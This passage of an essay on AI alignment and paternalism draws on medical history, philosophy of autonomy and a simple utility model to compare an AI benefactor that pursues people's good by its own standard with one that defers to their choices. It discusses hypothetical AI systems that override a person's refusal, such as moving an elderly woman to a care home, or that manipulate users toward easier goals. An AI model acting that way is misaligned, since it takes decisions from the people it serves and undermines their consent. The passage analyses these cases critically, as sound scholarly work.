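Cancer treatment improved over the same period, and this too could have changed what doctors told patients. Suppose a doctor cares only about her patients' health and peace of mind, and counts the distress of a cancer diagnosis as a loss of 3. If she can't treat the disease, telling the patient does only harm by her standard, so she keeps quiet. If a new treatment is worth 8 to the patient but requires the patient's cooperation, telling the patient produces a net gain of 5, so she does. Her behaviour has changed even though she has never considered what the patient wants to know.

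We can distinguish this doctor from a deferential one by looking at patients for whom no treatment will help. UChicago Medicine's *Few physicians share prognosis with dying cancer patients* describes a telephone survey of 258 Chicago-area doctors who had referred 326 patients to hospice care in 1996. The researchers asked how long each doctor really expected the patient to live, then what the doctor would say if the patient insisted on an estimate.

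| If the patient insisted, the doctor would | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Give their best estimate | 37% |
| Give no precise estimate | 23% |
| Give a deliberately inaccurate estimate | 40% |

Most of the inaccurate estimates were too hopeful. These doctors knew what the patient wanted, because in the imagined conversation the patient had just told them. Some may have refused to estimate because they didn't trust their own predictions, but this doesn't explain why others would have given a figure they didn't believe. Nearly twenty years after Novack's survey, the older attitude was still common in cases where the truth was least useful medically.

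In 1982, there was already a gap between what people wanted to know and what doctors would tell them. In a national survey that Annas describes, 96% of Americans said they would want to know if they had cancer, and 85% said they would want a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if their cancer was usually fatal within a year. Asked about a patient with advanced lung cancer, only 13% of doctors said they would give a straight statistical prognosis. Another 28% said they would tell the patient that they couldn't predict how long he or she would live, but would stress that most people in such cases live no longer than a year.

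Better treatments may also have changed what patients wanted. Most of the patients in Manchester thought doctors should tell only those whose cancer was curable. If many people felt that way in the 1950s, even a perfectly deferential doctor would have told more patients as cure rates rose. So the surveys of diagnosis can't show how much of the change came from greater deference, and the surveys of prognosis suggest quite a lot of it didn't.

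Consent to treatment is better evidence of deference, because it matters most when the patient may choose what the doctor thinks is worse. In Britain, the legal duty to inform patients grew stronger as medicine improved. An obstetrician must now mention a risk that could lead a woman to choose a caesarean the obstetrician considers unwise. Better treatments don't explain this change, because they give patients more to lose by refusing and so make it more tempting to overrule a refusal.

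### How much can one profession show?

The doctors of 1847 and 1961 show that people can sincerely care about others, know far more than they do, and still not defer to them for generations. Human kindness evidently doesn't produce deference automatically, which supports Soares. But the change between 1961 and 1977 was too quick for biology to explain or for most of the older doctors to have retired. Many of them had probably changed their minds, so ordinary adults can apparently learn, mid-career, some of what deference requires.

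Similar changes in other countries aren't independent cases. Doctors around the world read many of the same journals, and Aljubran credits globalization with part of the shift in Saudi Arabia. These changes therefore don't show that every caring profession would end up deferring to the people it serves.

American doctors could also adopt a norm that already existed outside medicine. The President's Commission considered respect for each person's right to set their own goals deeply embedded in American culture. Patients had long chosen their own religion, work and politicians, and the judges in the consent cases extended to medicine a principle that people already accepted in most of adult life. Medicine's history is therefore better evidence of how deference spreads to a new group of benefactors than of how it begins.

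## If autonomy is part of wellbeing, does the contrast disappear?

The doctors who hid cancer diagnoses in 1961 seem to have thought of a patient's good mainly as health and peace of mind. They might have behaved differently if they had believed that deciding for yourself is part of a good life. On that view, a doctor who overrules a patient takes something valuable from her even if the treatment works. A benefactor who cares only about people's wellbeing would then have a reason to respect their choices. If that reason were strong enough, benefiting people by one's own standards would lead to the same behaviour as deferring to them, and it would matter much less which disposition is more complex.

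The classic source for this idea is Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which calls the free development of individuality "one of the leading essentials of well-being" and gives several reasons for letting people choose how to live. A life is harder to fit than a coat, and even a coat fits a man only if it is made to his measure or he has a warehouse full to choose from. Judgment, like muscle, improves only with use. Finally, if someone has reasonable common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode".

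Mill's last reason is the hardest for a very capable benefactor to overcome. An AI that knew Rosa perfectly could choose a life that suited her and let her exercise her judgment where mistakes do little harm, but it couldn't make a life her own by choosing it for her.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that people in modern societies can prosper only if they largely shape their own lives, but that autonomy is valuable only when used to pursue worthwhile things. A benefactor that agreed might see little loss in stopping Rosa from doing something it considered worthless, although Raz thought coercion was usually too blunt a tool for this.

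The philosopher James Griffin imagined a "personal despot" who could give him more pleasant experiences than he could give himself. In a passage that Sumner quotes in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Griffin says he would still rather be his own master, because this would make his life better for him, so long as the despot's record would not be "much better than mine". Sumner asks how much better the record would have to be before Griffin agreed to a takeover.

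Sumner later argued that wellbeing consists in being happy with your life, provided that your happiness is informed and autonomous. If an assistant manipulated Rosa into loving the care home, she would not be well off on this theory, however happy she felt. A benefactor who accepted this theory would have a reason not to manipulate her that an assistant seeking only to satisfy her future wishes would lack. The benefactor would still have to work out which kinds of persuasion leave her happiness autonomous.

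### Putting a weight on choice

Let a person's wellbeing be *h* + *w*·*a*, where *h* is her health and comfort, *a* is her autonomy, and *w* is the weight the benefactor gives autonomy. Suppose that moving Rosa to the care home against her will would add 5 to *h* and take 1 from *a*. A more capable benefactor, with better medicine and a better care home, could add 20 to *h* while still taking 1 from *a*. The table shows how much her wellbeing would change in each case and what the benefactor would do.

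| Benefactor | Can add 5 to *h* | Can add 20 to *h* |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 3 on autonomy | +2, moves her | +17, moves her |
| Weight of 10 on autonomy | −5, leaves her at home | +10, moves her |
| Rule against overriding | Leaves her at home | Leaves her at home |

A weight of 10 protects Rosa from the first benefactor but not from the more capable one. Any finite weight can be outweighed by a large enough gain, and so can a fixed value on respecting her refusal. Only the rule protects her from both benefactors. Griffin's despot gets his takeover the same way, by improving his record.

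The benefactor also chooses the weight *w*. If Rosa chose it, she might pick 30, and then even the more capable benefactor would leave her at home. A benefactor who uses 10 overrules her about how much her independence matters and then about where she lives.

Capability can also help Rosa, though, because a more capable benefactor can do more for her with her consent. Suppose it could add 16 to *h* by curing her arthritis and making her house safe, both of which she would welcome. Moving her would then add only 4 more. With a weight of 10, the benefactor would leave her at home, but with a weight of 3 it would still move her. So its choice depends less on the size of the possible gain than on how much of that gain Rosa would refuse.

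### How much does choosing matter to people?

Psychologists have tried to measure the value of autonomy. In their self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan treat autonomy as a basic need in every culture. In *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2018) combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, with nearly 13,000 people. People who felt more autonomous also reported greater wellbeing. The correlation was a little under 0.5 and did not differ significantly between the two regions. Chirkov and colleagues (2003) found a similar link among 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States.

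These correlations may partly reflect happy people feeling freer. The researchers also count people as autonomous if they endorse what they are doing, whoever suggested it. A son who gladly enters the career his parents picked can score as highly as one who picked his own. This definition makes it more plausible that autonomy matters everywhere, but it also means that valuing autonomy protects people less from a benefactor that is good at getting them to endorse its plans.

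Choosing for oneself, in the narrower sense, seems to matter more to some people than to others. In *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999), Iyengar and Lepper gave children word puzzles. European American children did best when they picked the puzzles themselves, but Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had picked them.

A nursing home experiment also provides some evidence. Langer and Rodin (1976) encouraged residents on one floor to take responsibility for themselves, and let them choose a plant to look after and a night to watch a film. On another floor, staff emphasized that they would care for the residents, and nurses watered their plants. Three weeks later, 93% of the first group had improved overall, while 71% of the second group had declined. The study included only 91 residents, and other differences between the floors may have contributed to the results.

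If the result is right, small choices can do people a lot of good. But an own-standard benefactor could act on it by moving Rosa to the care home and letting her choose a plant. None of these studies measured how much health people would give up to decide something important, so they support giving autonomy some weight but don't show how much. Even an accurate average weight would be too low for someone who cared unusually strongly about her own house.

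### A wish or a decision?

Some philosophers think a person's decision shouldn't be weighed against other considerations at all. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, describes four ways a person's right to decide could relate to their good. The table lists them and what each implies for a benefactor.

| How the right relates to the person's good | When a benefactor may override |
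|---|---|
| People have the right only because using it does them good | When overriding would clearly do more good |
| Interference always does more harm than it prevents | Never, because it can't do more good |
| The right is basic, and matters more than wellbeing | Never, in matters that are the person's own |
| The right and wellbeing both count, and neither has priority | When wellbeing matters more in that case |

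Mill wanted to reduce harm and to oppose all paternalism towards competent adults. He could do both if interference always did more harm than it prevented, and Feinberg thinks Mill must have been tempted to believe this. But Mill showed only that interference always does some harm. In the formula, overriding someone always lowers *w*·*a*, but it may raise *h* by more. Mill himself allowed interference with people who agree to become slaves.

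Feinberg prefers to treat the right as basic, and compares it to a country's sovereignty. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty, though less seriously than jets over its capital, and the convenience of the fishing doesn't excuse the violation. He asks readers to imagine that someone else wants to block a choice of theirs. They would be glad to learn that they had a fact wrong, but if they knew the facts and thought the risk worth taking, they would not be glad to have someone replace their values, even with better ones.

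According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg held that a benefit someone would not voluntarily seek is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. In the example, the 20 units of health would not count as a reason for forcing Rosa to move, so nothing would need to outweigh them.

A benefactor can also fail to respect someone while doing exactly what he wants. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) describes Bob, who needs a feeding tube after a stroke. Bob understands the operation and refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. His doctor treats this wish as one part of his good, weighs it against the benefits of the tube, and concludes that it matters more. She tells him she has decided that he shouldn't have the operation, because he doesn't want it. Bob could reasonably answer that it wasn't her decision.

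Groll says the doctor treated Bob's will as "substantially decisive", meaning the weightiest consideration, when she should have treated it as "structurally decisive", meaning that it settled the matter and made the other considerations irrelevant to her. He compares this to following an order. You can have a reason to comply with a demand even if you know that complying will do no good, whereas someone's making a claim gives you no reason to believe it if you know it is false.

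Unlike a refusal in the off-switch game, a refusal that counts as a demand therefore does not lose weight as the benefactor becomes more confident in its own opinion.

Groll accepts that deciding for himself may be part of Bob's good, and he thinks the weighing approach is right for some people. Carl needs the same tube as Bob, but he is confused, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, and has never been competent to make decisions like this. His wish can still be the most important consideration, because operating on someone who resists may do more harm than good, and because shaping his own life as far as he can may be good for him. But someone else has to decide. A benefactor who applies the weighing approach to everyone treats them all as people who, like Carl, need someone else to decide for them.

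A benefactor who respects demands must therefore judge who is competent to make them, and a very capable AI might set the standard so high that nobody met it. The right may not be absolute either. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul 2022) attributes to Groll the view that paternalism towards competent adults always violates a right and is wrong to that extent. If a large enough benefit could justify violating the right, the benefactor must again weigh people's demands against what would benefit them, and a capable one may be able to offer a benefit that large.

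Darwall (2006) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, with a more everyday example. A middle-aged woman moves back in with her parents, who want her to eat her broccoli. They fully consider how good it is for her to make her own choices, and still conclude that she would be better off if they pressed her to eat it. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, but that even if they were right, pressing her would fail to respect her, because she has the authority to demand that they leave such choices to her.

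### Less weight, or much more

Some philosophers who defend paternalism think autonomy has value, but not enough to protect many bad choices. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) imagines someone about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. If he refused to believe your warning, you would grab his arm. Conly thinks smoking is essentially similar, because people often reason badly even when they know the facts. She would ban cigarettes, and her only limit on paternalism is that its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological burden on the people it restricts.

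Conly gives autonomy a low weight, but she wants to help people reach the goals they already have rather than impose new ones, much like the participants in *Free to Fail?* who took away a mistaken person's gamble. This works well in the antifreeze case, but less well for a smoker who knows the risks and thinks the pleasure is worth a few years of life. If the benefactor counts that choice as an error because it would itself value the years more, it is applying its own standard.

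Conly also answers the worry that paternalism would give some people power over others. She argues that everyone reasons badly in these ways, so no group can claim the right to rule the rest, and an elected government should make the laws. This answer depends on the benefactors having the same weaknesses as the people they help, so it would offer little protection from an AI that reasoned much better than any human.

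Someone who wants to protect choice could instead make the weight on autonomy very large. With a weight of 1,000, the benefactor would take 1 unit of autonomy from Rosa by moving her only if that added more than 1,000 to her health. But a large weight can also give the benefactor a stronger reason to override her. Suppose moving her reduces her autonomy by 1 unit now but prevents a fall that would leave her unable to do things for herself, reducing it by 3 units later. The move gains her 2 units overall, which is worth 6 if the weight is 3 and 2,000 if the weight is 1,000.

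Feinberg describes an extreme version of this, in which someone drags a struggling man across the border from a police state into a liberal democracy. The man now has many more options, but Feinberg thinks that forcing them on him violated his autonomy.

Darwall explains the difference by distinguishing autonomy as something good from autonomy as something people can claim. Suppose that if you interfered with one person, the shock of seeing it would stop somebody else from interfering with another in the same way. The total amount of autonomy is the same either way, so a benefactor who only adds it up has no reason to hold back. But if people have a claim to make their own choices, you have a reason not to interfere with the first person yourself. No value of *w* can add this reason to the formula, because the formula measures only how much autonomy people end up with.

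### If wellbeing is getting what you want

The contrast seems to disappear if wellbeing is getting what you want. In the economists' notation, *S* would then equal *V*, because the benefactor's standard would be the beneficiary's own ranking. A benefactor who believed this theory would give the friend the cinema tickets she wants and sincerely call them the best thing for her.

The theory has trouble with people who want things for reasons other than their own good. Darwall gives the example of environmentalists who work tirelessly for results that may come long after they are dead. Those results can hardly benefit the environmentalists as much as they care about them. Or suppose Rosa wants to give most of her savings to a charity, knowing that she will be less comfortable. If wellbeing is getting what she wants, the gift makes her better off and is hardly a sacrifice. Most people would say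 the gift makes her worse off. If so, a benefactor concerned only with her wellbeing has a reason to stop her, while a deferential one would help her send the money.

Even if the theory is true, the benefactor has to decide which desires to count. If it counts what Rosa would want with better information, it can override what she says now, as Wright's imagined system might. Its deference also depends on its belief about what wellbeing is. If it came to think wellbeing was pleasure instead, it would stop deferring without becoming any less benevolent.

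Darwall suspects that economists and philosophers who measure wellbeing by preferences may be responding to the idea that people have a claim to something like a vote in matters that concern them, rather than to a view about what benefits people. If so, the theory is popular because it expresses respect for people's choices, and it is a mistake to present that respect as an account of what is good for them.

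### Counting the bits again

Adding autonomy to a benefactor's standard makes the standard longer. In the example with eight options, a benefactor who balances its own standard against people's wishes needs the 3-bit standard, the 50-bit pointer, and a weight. If the weight can take any of 16 values, specifying it takes 4 bits, for a total of 57. On this simple count, a standard that includes respect for people's choices is slightly more complex than deference alone.

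The pointer in that example only had to predict what people would choose. To measure autonomy, a benefactor also has to know when a choice is really someone's own. Grill, in *Respect for what?*, points out that a person may choose one thing while preferring another, and might prefer a third if she lost some false beliefs. He proposes respecting both choices and preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. Specifying which choices and preferences count would take more bits, but a deferential benefactor has to specify this too, so it doesn't make either disposition simpler.

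A benefactor could save bits by using a cruder measure of autonomy, such as the number of choices a person makes each day. By that measure, Rosa might gain autonomy in a care home that let her choose every meal, film and curtain, even though she had no say in whether to live there.

An AI might avoid the extra length if it had learned about good lives from human writing. Its concept of a good life would probably include some freedom to choose, so "what is good for her" could be as short a pointer as "what she wants". But the AI would also learn from that writing how much weight to give autonomy. People disagree about this, as the older people interviewed in Los Angeles did about life support, so a single weight would suit some of them badly.

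The benefactor could instead give autonomy whatever weight each person gives it. Someone who wanted her son to decide for her could set the weight low. If there were no upper limit, Rosa could set it high enough that her refusal would amount to a veto. The contrast would then largely disappear, but only because the benefactor would be deferring to her about how much her choices count.

### Leaving the decision with the user

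Two recent proposals for AI that promotes people's long-term good try to leave this decision with the user. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer an optional mode that aims at lasting wellbeing instead of approval in the moment. The user would choose whether the AI acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who helps with thinking, or a coach who challenges them. The coach would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it.

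Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, similarly distinguish guidance people have agreed to from "technocratic imposition". They warn that an AI can become paternalistic if it treats wellbeing as a single thing to maximize. They argue that users should be able to choose a system that helps them live up to their deeper goals, or one that just follows instructions.

In Groll's terms, letting the user overrule the coach makes the user's will structurally decisive, however much good the coach expects its advice to do. So these proposals don't rely on giving autonomy enough weight within wellbeing. They also fit Feinberg's view that people may freely give up some of their options, since a user who asks for a strict coach is making her own choice.

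The right to overrule, like any right to refuse, offers little protection against persuasion. Anderson and colleagues suggest judging the AI partly by whether users later have fewer regrets and make progress towards their goals. A coach could do well by both measures by gradually talking someone into easier goals, as the assistant might talk Rosa into the care home.
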